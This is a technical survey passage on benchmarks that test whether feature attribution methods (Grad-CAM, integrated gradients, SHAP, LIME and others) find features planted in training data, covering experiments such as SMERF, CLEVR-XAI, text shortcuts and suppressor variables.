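Researchers can control the training data to produce working networks that differ in whether they use a particular cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* gives the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialized cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, the detector may learn to use it, because most images with the timestamp show cancer. Nobody would know about an accidental timestamp in advance, but experimenters can add one on purpose and check whether an attribution map highlights it.

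Most of these experiments follow the same recipe:

1. Choose a feature, such as a timestamp, and record where it appears in each input.
2. Change the training data so that the label depends on the feature.
3. Train a network on the changed data.
4. Verify that the network relies on the feature, usually by measuring its accuracy on examples where nothing else predicts the label.
5. Compute attribution maps and measure how much of the attribution falls on the feature.

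The fourth step provides evidence about the model as well as the data, and the pointing game on labelled objects has no equivalent step. Experiments differ in how strong this evidence is and in how complex a rule the network has to learn.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, so the object gives no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The table shows the accuracy of both networks in percent, where guessing would give about 10%.

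| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |

The object clearly has a far larger effect on the object network than on the scene network. But neither network was trained on images with grey backgrounds, so the last row is weaker evidence than the second.

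These results don't say how much attribution the object should get in either network, so Yang and Kim score differences. Let g(f, x) be the average attribution over the object's pixels in network f's map of image x, with the map scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model contrast score is

mean of g(object network, x) − mean of g(scene network, x)

over correctly classified images. If the maps average 0.6 over the objects for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the score is 0.4. Taking the difference stops a method from looking good on the scene network merely by giving every pixel a low score.

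The input dependence rate uses only the scene network and is the percentage of images in which g is lower when the object is present than when the original scene is visible in the same place. The scene network was more confident in 86.7% of its correct answers when the object was absent, so the patch of scene should matter more than the object that covers it. Randomly chosen regions give a rate of about 50%.

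Grad-CAM did well on both measures. The plain gradient had a high input dependence rate but a low model contrast score. Its maps usually gave less attribution to a pasted object than to the scene behind it, yet they changed little between a network that needed the object and one that did not.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful a dog was for recognizing a scene. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 points until dogs appeared in seven kinds of scene, and then almost vanished. Experimenters who set how often a feature appears therefore still have to measure how much the network relies on it.

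Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed these accuracy drops closely. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges in every network, whether or not the dog mattered. This result is better evidence against guided backpropagation than its failure on random weights, because all of these networks could do their task.

### Making accuracy depend on the planted feature

A network might not use a feature that perfectly predicts the label. If every dog in the training images is indoors and every bird is outdoors, the network could learn the animals, the backgrounds or both. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* removes this ambiguity by making the images' original content a poor predictor of the label.

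For a task with two classes, the procedure keeps each image's label with probability r and flips it otherwise. It then alters the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, and the limit is 50%. If a network then classifies 190 of 200 test images correctly, it must be using the watermark, because the probability of doing this by guessing is less than one in a trillion.

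The experiments used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, and five kinds of alteration:

- blurring around the edges of the image
- darkening in the centre
- a vertical stripe of shifted colours
- a vertical stripe of random pixels
- a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four random digits

The correct region contains every pixel that the alteration could have changed, even in unaltered images. A network can recognize the negative class from the absence of the watermark, and a faithful map might then mark the place where the watermark would have been.

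Of 100 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution in their maps should have fallen inside the correct region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so even a uniform map would have scored about 40%.

The maps usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For most methods, attribution to the altered region did not rise steadily as the network learned to use the alteration or as the experimenters made it more visible. SHAP's maps of watermarks were the main exception, but SHAP worked best on the most visible watermarks, which people are most likely to notice without a map.

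The experimenters also tested partial reliance by raising r, so that the bird itself became informative again. They used Shapley values to calculate how the credit for the network's accuracy should be divided. Take r = 0.8 and a network that is always right. Its accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% whenever the alteration is available. Averaging over the two orders in which the bird and the alteration could become available, the alteration earns at least

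½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. For a perfect network in general, its share is at least 1.5 − r.

SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, and the gradient stayed within the predicted range for images that contained a watermark. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no such trend. These results are weaker evidence than those at r = 0.5, because the formula divides credit for accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map explains a single output.

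### Questions about rendered scenes

Experimenters can also train a network to answer questions about images, so that changing the question changes which object matters while the image stays the same. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

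Each question comes with a small program that finds the answer step by step, and the objects the program selects, rather than a planted shortcut, define the correct region. For the question above, the region is the sphere. For a question that compares two objects, the narrowest version of the region contains both, and wider versions add the objects the program considers along the way. A method that marks the most noticeable object regardless of the question will do badly on this test.

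The evidence that the network uses the right object is less direct than with shuffled labels. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the plain background contained little else it could use, although it could have judged an object's shape from its shadow. Questions about colour should depend on the object itself. When Arras and colleagues tested only those questions, the scores of the best three methods rose by no more than 0.02.

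The table shows the average mass share inside the correct region, using the narrowest version for complex questions.

| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 |

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Arras and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept those that scored best on the simple questions. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a baseline image of the average colour but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no ground truth to guide that choice.

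CLEVR-XAI ranks guided backpropagation far above Grad-CAM, while Yang and Kim's contrast score ranks them in the opposite order. CLEVR-XAI measures where attribution falls in one network, and the contrast score measures how it changes between networks. A method that always outlines the objects can therefore do well on the first test but poorly on the second, because its map stays the same when a network ignores those objects. Object size probably matters too, since Yang and Kim's pasted objects were large and Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. When Arras and colleagues kept only the questions about objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's top-k share rose from 0.17 to 0.55. They attribute its poor results to the way it averages gradients across the image, which also caused its errors on disconnected grids.

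### Shortcuts in text

Text makes some of this easier, because experimenters can invent a word that appears nowhere else. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in film reviews and online comments. They write the words as #0 and #1, and used three rules:

- Single word: #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- Word in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
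- Ordered pair: both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They copied real examples, inserted the words at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. These additions made each dataset 20% larger. For rules that need two words, they also added single invented words to some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone would not reveal the label.

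They verified in two ways that the networks relied on the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the networks trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks of the same design trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts predicted the labels. Accuracy on the ordinary test data hardly changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcut.

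The table shows results on long film reviews for an LSTM network, which reads the words in sequence, and for BERT, a transformer. The score is the top-k share, where k is one for the single-word rule and two for the other rules. A method that always finds one word of a pair and misses the other scores 0.50.

| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
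|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, average | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows start from the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and a method has to reduce it to one score. Taking the length of the gradient works very well for BERT. Averaging its components lets positive and negative values cancel, and works badly. Other researchers had preferred the average because it keeps a sign.

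On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single word every time but scored only 0.35 when the rule needed a word in context. A researcher who tested only the single word would have confidently chosen this method. Bastings and colleagues trained each network once, so small differences in the table may not be reliable, but this difference is large.

Some text networks compute attention weights, which control how much each word's representation contributes to the result, and people often read these weights as attributions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* tested this reading on beer reviews with random labels. The experimenters changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text.

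They then made the articles informative in only the first half of each review. One network put nearly all its attention on the informative articles, but the pattern did not hold when they retrained it. Over eleven training runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A good attention map from one network is therefore poor evidence that another network of the same design will produce one.

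### A letter and two boxes

In most of these tests, one feature or a fixed pair of features determines the answer. Kim and colleagues, who raised the problem of the hitter and the baseball bat, built the SMERF benchmark to test cases where one object's role depends on another. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels with a black background. Each may contain the letter A or B, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels), all in random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which they call buckets.

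They then labelled the buckets according to seven rules and trained a small convolutional network for each rule, leaving out any buckets the rule did not label. For example, a rule based on the letter gives no label to images without one.

| Rule | The label is positive if | Buckets used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The large box is present | 12 |
| 2 | The letter is B | 8 |
| 3 | Both boxes are present | 12 |
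| 4 | With the small box: the large box is present. Without it: the letter is B | 10 |
| 5 | With the large box: the small box is present. Without it: the letter is B | 10 |
| 6 | With the small box: the letter is B. Without it: the large box is present | 10 |
| 7 | With the large box: the letter is B. Without it: the small box is present | 10 |

Rules 1 and 2 depend on a single object, and the other five on interactions. Rule 3 shows how a label turns into an answer key:

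| Boxes in the image | Label | The map should mark | The map should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Negative | No object | The letter, if present |
| Small box only | Negative | No object | The letter, if present |
| Large box only | Negative | No object | The letter, if present |
| Both | Positive | Both boxes | The letter, if present |

An image with one box is negative because the other box is missing, and a missing box has no pixels to mark. So only the three buckets with both boxes can test whether a map marks the right objects.

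Kim and colleagues verified what the network relied on by measuring accuracy separately in each bucket. For rule 3, accuracy was at least 96.8% in all twelve buckets. This is strong evidence, because a network that used the letter by mistake would fail in at least one of them. They could also generate images that differed in only one object, to confirm which objects changed the prediction.

They tested ten methods, some in several versions:

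- the gradient and SmoothGrad
- guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which also changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs
- integrated gradients
- LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method
- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and DeepSHAP, which combines that idea with Shapley values
- Grad-CAM

Their main measure was the mass share on the relevant objects, and they counted a share above 0.5 as a success. They also computed the mass share on the irrelevant objects, and the IoU between the relevant objects and the highest-scoring pixels, keeping as many pixels as those objects contain.

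With one relevant object, most methods did reasonably well, with an average IoU above 0.5. Measured by the share of attribution on the relevant object, the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation fell short. Attribution also shifted towards irrelevant objects whenever they were present, even though the networks ignored them. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT, put more than half of its attribution on the relevant object in every bucket for both single-object rules.

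With interacting objects, no method reached an average IoU of 0.5 on any of the five rules. Mass share scores were slightly higher, with integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reaching 0.5 on average. Results for individual buckets were much worse, and in some buckets irrelevant objects got more attribution than relevant ones. Integrated gradients marked nearly every object under every rule, so a person looking at its maps could not have worked out which rule the network had learned.

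Two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, showed the same pattern. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs improved the gradient's maps for the single-object rules, but every method still did worse on interactions. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, each method's mass share in its worst bucket fell well below 0.5, even for the single-object rules.

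Both measures pool the relevant objects, so even a good score would have left some doubt. Under rule 3, a map that marked only the large box would get a perfect mass share, even though the label depends equally on the small box. SMERF may therefore overstate how well the methods describe interactions.

### Why success on one feature does not carry over

A network that has learned rule 1 needs to detect only the large box. Under rule 5, it has to detect both boxes and the letter, because each matters in some images. A faithful map then has to separate the features that determined the network's answer for a given image from the others it detected.

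Rule 5 can be written as a formula. Let L and S be 1 if the large and small boxes are present and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the letter is B and 0 otherwise:

f = L × S + (1 − L) × B

If an image has the large box and the letter B but no small box, the output is 0, so the label is negative. Changing the letter would make no difference because the large box cancels its effect, so the correct region is the large box alone.

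Integrated gradients, with an empty image as the baseline, gives the large box and the letter attributions of the same size, so half of the total magnitude goes to an object that the map should avoid. At a fraction α of the way along the path, L and B both equal α and S is 0. The gradient with respect to L is S − B = −α, which averages −½ over the path. The gradient with respect to B is 1 − L = 1 − α, which averages ½.

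The calculation is correct. Integrated gradients measures how the output changes along a path from an empty image to this one, and the letter affects the output along that path. SMERF's answer key instead records what determines the label once all the objects are in place. Under rule 1, where f = L, both give all the credit to the large box, so a single-object test cannot distinguish between them.

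The experimental results match this calculation. For rule 5, Kim and colleagues compared fifteen versions of the methods, and thirteen of them did worst on images with the large box and the letter B. Most gave the letter more attribution than the box. Occlusion, which was not among the ten methods, would get the idealized formula right, since removing the letter changes nothing and removing the box changes the output from 0 to 1. But occlusion can miss two features when either one alone is enough for the answer, because removing just one of them doesn't change the output.

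LRP's score on CLEVR-XAI fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 on complex questions, which seems to contradict these results. But those questions name or describe the relevant objects, which helps the network select them, while in SMERF the network has to work out from the image itself whether the letter counts. Arras and colleagues also left out counting questions and questions whose correct answer was that no such object exists, which removed some of the hardest cases. A high score on several relevant objects therefore doesn't show that a method can handle interactions.

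### Newer architectures

Most of the planted image tests used convolutional networks, and their results may not apply to other architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen attribution methods on eight convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. The study used real images without planted features, so it did not directly measure faithfulness to a known cue.

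Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ had the best scores inside object boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers. Replacing the boxes with exact outlines showed that much of this apparent advantage came from a measure on which high scores were too easy to get. Both methods did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which exchanges information between patches with less computation. In the text experiments, where the correct answer was known, results also differed between BERT and the LSTM.

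FunnyBirds, a synthetic benchmark from 2023, covers both convolutional networks and standard vision transformers. In their 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe its images as computer-generated birds built from five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Each class has its own combination of parts. Researchers can measure how much each part matters without deciding in advance which one the network should use, which is useful for studying a new architecture whose behavior they do not yet know.

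*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* recommends that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a model that matters. They would first train models that are certain to use known features, then check that the explanation method they plan to use highlights those features. Given the results for BERT and SMERF, these practice models should have the same architecture as the real one, and some of their planted features should interact.

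## When the planted answer is not what the model computes

Planting a feature controls what determines the label, but a network may still compute its answer in another way. A benchmark that assumes the network uses the planted feature can therefore score a faithful attribution map as wrong, even when the network predicts every label correctly.

### A feature that helps without predicting anything

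Suppose doctors use a blood test to detect a disease. Let z be 1 for people who have the disease and −1 for people who do not. The measured value x₁ also contains a baseline d, which varies from person to person and has nothing to do with the disease. A second feature, x₂, records the baseline alone:

y = z, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

A measured value x₁ of 2 could come from a sick person with a baseline x₂ of 1 or a healthy person with a baseline of 3, so x₁ alone is not enough to identify the disease. The model x₁ − x₂ removes the baseline and is always right. But x₂ on its own gives no information about the disease, because sick and healthy people have the same range of baselines. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

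x₂ is unimportant under data-level ground truth because it has no statistical association with the label. Under model-level ground truth, however, it matters as much as x₁, because raising either feature by 1 changes the output by 1. The table shows the scores for a sick person whose baseline is 3, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion (zero baseline) | 4 | −3 |
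| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Data-level ground truth | Important | Unimportant |
| Model-level ground truth | Important | Important |

Only Pattern, which Stefan Haufe and others introduced in 2014, agrees with the data-level answer. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did pixel flipping, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

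Keeping only the highest-scoring features does not solve the problem. The suppressor's weight is c × s₁ / s₂ times as large as the other feature's weight, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight as the feature that contains the signal.

### The experiments on small images

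In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested explanation methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. A class-dependent signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was therefore useless alone, but it helped a classifier remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths and counted only the signal pixels as correct.

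At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. Pattern and three related methods separated the signal pixels from the others almost perfectly, and SHAP and LRP did moderately well. For LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values, the probability that a signal pixel scored higher than another pixel levelled off at about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. LRP and the shuffling methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

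The low-scoring maps may have represented the classifiers accurately, since using the upper right corner could help with classification. Pattern did well because it measures almost the same association that defines the correct answer. Wilming and colleagues point out that the covariance between each pixel and the label is enough for an optimal score, and computing it doesn't require a classifier. They also found that the maps from two of the best methods barely resembled the images they were explaining and mostly followed the statistics of the training data.

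Pattern can also make the opposite error, giving a high score to a feature the model ignores. If we add a third feature, x₃ = z, to the blood test and keep the model x₁ − x₂, Pattern gives x₃ a score of 1, the same as x₁, although changing x₃ has no effect on the output. A developer could not use Pattern to find out whether a cancer detector relies on a timestamp, because Pattern would also flag a timestamp that the detector ignores.

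### The argument over suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the data-level criterion by considering how people use explanations. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, and a model uses the patient's sex to correct for this. A doctor who sees that sex was important to the model may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Another doctor, who knows that it does not, may wrongly reject the model. Similarly, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the attribution score doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or removing the effect of sex from another variable.

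Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model like x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂ at all. Its output equals z, which is statistically independent of x₂. If a person's baseline really changed, x₁ and x₂ would change together, and the output would stay the same. But if a clerk entered the wrong baseline, only x₂ would change, and the model could give the wrong diagnosis. An auditor relying on a map that gave x₂ a score of zero would miss this risk.

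*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) objects that the weights 1 and −1 suggest equal contributions from the two features, although x₂ contains only the suppressor. The features do contribute equally to the calculation, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that both are informative about the disease.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wilming and colleagues accepted in 2021 that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, although they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, while a regulator needs to know why it uses a particular one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose the model-level answer for their evaluation framework, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. This is the right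 choice for testing faithfulness, but anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the disease from a faithful map still needs to know about the data.

The data-level criterion can also fail when features interact. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two random on-off features is on. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A criterion that checks one feature at a time would count both as unimportant.

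Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that checking features one at a time is not enough. Their method considers features together, but it requires a diagram of which variables cause which. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is coded as 1 or 0. A reading of 133 is typical of a diabetic with a carbohydrate intake of 20 and of a healthy person with an intake of 120. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes. The new method gives breakfast a score of zero because it is unrelated to whether the patient is diabetic. That score is sensible for the disease, but it would misdescribe an accurate model, which has to use breakfast.

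Wilming and colleagues consider it hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather can act as suppressors in photographs. A classifier that separates white dogs from grey ones might use the snow to judge how bright the light was, even if snow is equally common behind both. A faithful map would then mark the snow, but a benchmark with boxes around the dogs would penalize the map.

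### A block that carries no label information

BlockMNIST, which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2021, raises a similar problem for gradients. According to a February 2026 review of image benchmarks by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a "null" pattern of the same kind for both labels. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The benchmark measures what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels lie in the null block. Shah and colleagues found that input gradients highlight both the null block and the digit.

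A simple model shows how the map could be right even though it looks wrong. Let t and b describe the top and bottom blocks, with a value of 1 for a handwritten 1, −1 for a handwritten 0 and 0 for the null pattern. The model f = t + b classifies every image correctly. When the top block is a handwritten 1 and the bottom block is null, t = 1 and b = 0. The gradient is 1 for both blocks, which is accurate because changing the null block into a digit would change the output. Gradient times input and occlusion both give 1 for the top block and 0 for the bottom, which is also accurate because the null block added nothing to this output.

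In this example, the benchmark penalizes the gradient map even though the map correctly shows how the output would change and the model is not faulty. Reading the gradient as a record of what produced the answer would still be misleading, and BlockMNIST is fair evidence against doing so.

A trained network might also use the null block to locate the digit, since a null pattern in one half of the image means the digit must be in the other. Researchers could test this by training a network on some images with a blank in place of the null pattern, then swapping one for the other. If the output changed, the network would be relying on the null block, and the benchmark's answer would be wrong. If the output did not change, a method that claims to divide up the output should attribute little or none of it to the block.

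### Networks written by hand

One way to know what a network uses is to choose its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that high accuracy on artificial data is not enough to establish this. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter, but a network they trained to 100% accuracy on the training data used only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that assumed the network used both would have penalized a faithful attribution map for leaving the centre blank.

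They therefore wrote a convolutional network by hand to identify which of several target colours covers the most pixels. Its basic component detects a whole number. Let G(i) be 1 if the input is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The detector for the number 5 is

D = ReLU(G(4) − G(5))

An input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while an input of 7 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the network runs three detectors, adds their results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. By construction, the pixels that matter are exactly those in the coloured patches.

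Zhang and colleagues scored each map with F1, which combines the share of attribution on relevant pixels with how fully the map covers them. A method failed if its score was below 0.5. The result often depended on the method's settings:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with the true background colour the background gets exactly zero.
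- LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into patches.
- DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels, but it could not reliably tell evidence for a colour from evidence against it.

The same network can be used to check perturbation tests directly. Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues made a version of their network that behaves unpredictably whenever the input contains a new colour. They ranked the attribution methods by each of three perturbation tests and by agreement with the known answer. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking by agreement. Sensitivity-N, one of the tests, compares the total attribution of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them.

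| Perturbation test | Network ignores new colours | Network reacts unpredictably to new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the unpredictable version, the insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. This supports the long-standing worry about unnatural inputs, but the researchers chose how the network would malfunction, and real networks may react less strongly.

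Because the network was designed to have a known answer, it is unlike any that training would produce. It is comparable in size to a small image classifier, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but each of its number detectors responds with a sharp peak at one exact value. Every relevant pixel sits on such a peak, where the gradient is not well defined, so gradient methods may fail here for reasons that are much less common in trained networks. The network also has no attention layers, unlike the hand-built transformers that researchers use to test explanations of language models. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as a counterexample to the claim that a method works on every network of this type, but they do not treat a pass as proof of that claim.

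Guidotti's transparent classifiers from 2021 are simpler still. His image generator divides black pictures into grids of cells and adds a known pattern to half of the pictures. The classifier only checks for that pattern, so the pattern is the correct explanation. For tabular data, the classifiers are sets of rules. There is no doubt about what these classifiers rely on, but they are not trained networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME, and not gradient methods, which need a network's internal calculations.

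### Measuring importance by removing parts

FunnyBirds, the benchmark of computer-generated birds, keeps a trained network and measures what it uses. The importance of part j is the change in the output when the part disappears:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

When the researchers remove a wing, they can show the background behind it instead of leaving a grey patch. The training images also include birds with missing parts. The edited images therefore resemble the training images, which avoids the main weakness of ordinary perturbation tests.

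Like occlusion, this measure gives each of two parts a score of zero if either one alone is enough to identify the species. To cover this case, FunnyBirds separately checks whether an explanation highlights a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. It also measures how much attribution goes to parts that do not matter.

In their February review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected networks designed to provide their own explanations to do better than methods applied afterwards. They report that results from the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues contradicted this, but they note no such conflict for FunnyBirds. One limitation of FunnyBirds is that it doesn't use natural images. Each bird also consists of a few parts with one importance value each, so the values can't be used to check whether a map marks the right place within a wing.

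Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended the same procedure to other kinds of data for their evaluation framework. They turned the birds into silhouettes, which reduced the number of distinguishable species from 50 to 47. They made a time series from each silhouette by following its outline and recording the distance to a fixed centre. To measure the importance of a wing, they removed it from the picture and converted the new outline into a time series. This measures the wing's importance to the model even when the model is often wrong, so they could use a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63.

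The table shows how well six methods matched the measured importance on silhouettes. A perfect match has an overlap of 1 and a divergence of 0. AUC measures how well a map separates relevant positions from random ones, and is 0.5 for a random map.

| Method | Overlap (high is good) | AUC (high is good) | Divergence (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
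| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME was last by overlap but first by the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that its patches separate the bird from the background, which raises its AUC, but that it does not give each part the right importance. The overlap scores varied greatly between images, with standard deviations above 0.4 for the three leading methods, so their lead is weak evidence that they are better. On the time series, RISE was best by all three measures.

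For tabular data, they trained a network on three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label depended on whether this sum was greater than 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

They defined a feature's importance as the change in the network's output when the feature fell by one step. The gradient's overlap with this ground truth was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME. But a tiny step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the step size, so much of the gradient's high score follows from how the test defines importance.

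The choice of step can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose the model is the sum, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by about 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by about 0.0028. But setting x₁ to zero reduces the sum by 0.5, and setting x₂ to zero reduces it by only 0.18. Small steps keep the inputs realistic, but the answer they give is not a fair standard for methods that compare an input with a zero baseline.

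### Why the benchmarks disagree

The February review classifies sixteen image benchmarks by how they define the right answer. In twelve, the model learns to detect whether an element is present, and the explanation is supposed to highlight that element. Three assign importance in advance. In one of these, the model judges whether a circle is larger than a square, and the two shapes are supposed to get attributions of opposite sign. Only FunnyBirds measures importance from the model's behaviour.

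The twelve benchmarks differ greatly in how well they justify their answers. DiFull disconnects the irrelevant tiles, and the developers of SMERF checked accuracy for every combination of objects. The review also includes two datasets by Ross and colleagues, whose main aim was not to evaluate explanations:

- Toy Color consists of images of 5 by 5 pixels, which a model can classify by either of two rules. One is whether the four corners have the same colour, and the other is whether three pixels in the top row all have different colours. The benchmark counts both groups of pixels as correct, so a faithful map of a network that uses only the corners would look incomplete.
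- Decoy MNIST adds a grey patch to the corner of each handwritten digit. Its shade depends on the label in the training images but is random in the test images. The review gives the digit as the correct answer, but a network can learn the shade instead, and a faithful map would then mark the patch.

Differences in models and data probably only partly explain why the benchmarks favour different explanation methods, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest them as the reason.

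Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may not be real. The sixteen benchmarks covered 32 methods in total, but no method appeared in more than eleven of them, so two benchmarks could have different winners because they tested different methods. Methods with the same name may also have had different settings, and in AttributionLab changing the settings was enough to turn a pass into a failure.

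Scoring also accounts for some of it. In the silhouette experiment, LIME came last by one measure and first by two others, even though the network, images, maps and measured importance were the same, so neither the model nor the task can explain the difference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite their framework's results as support for a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no explanation method can be best at every task, but a ranking that changes with the measure is poor evidence for this.

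There is also good evidence that a method's accuracy really does depend on the model. Bastings and colleagues planted a single invented word as a shortcut in both an LSTM and BERT, and gradient times input found it far more reliably in the LSTM under the same scoring. In other cases the reason is known exactly. Guided backpropagation, for example, reduces to the gradient in a network without ReLUs.

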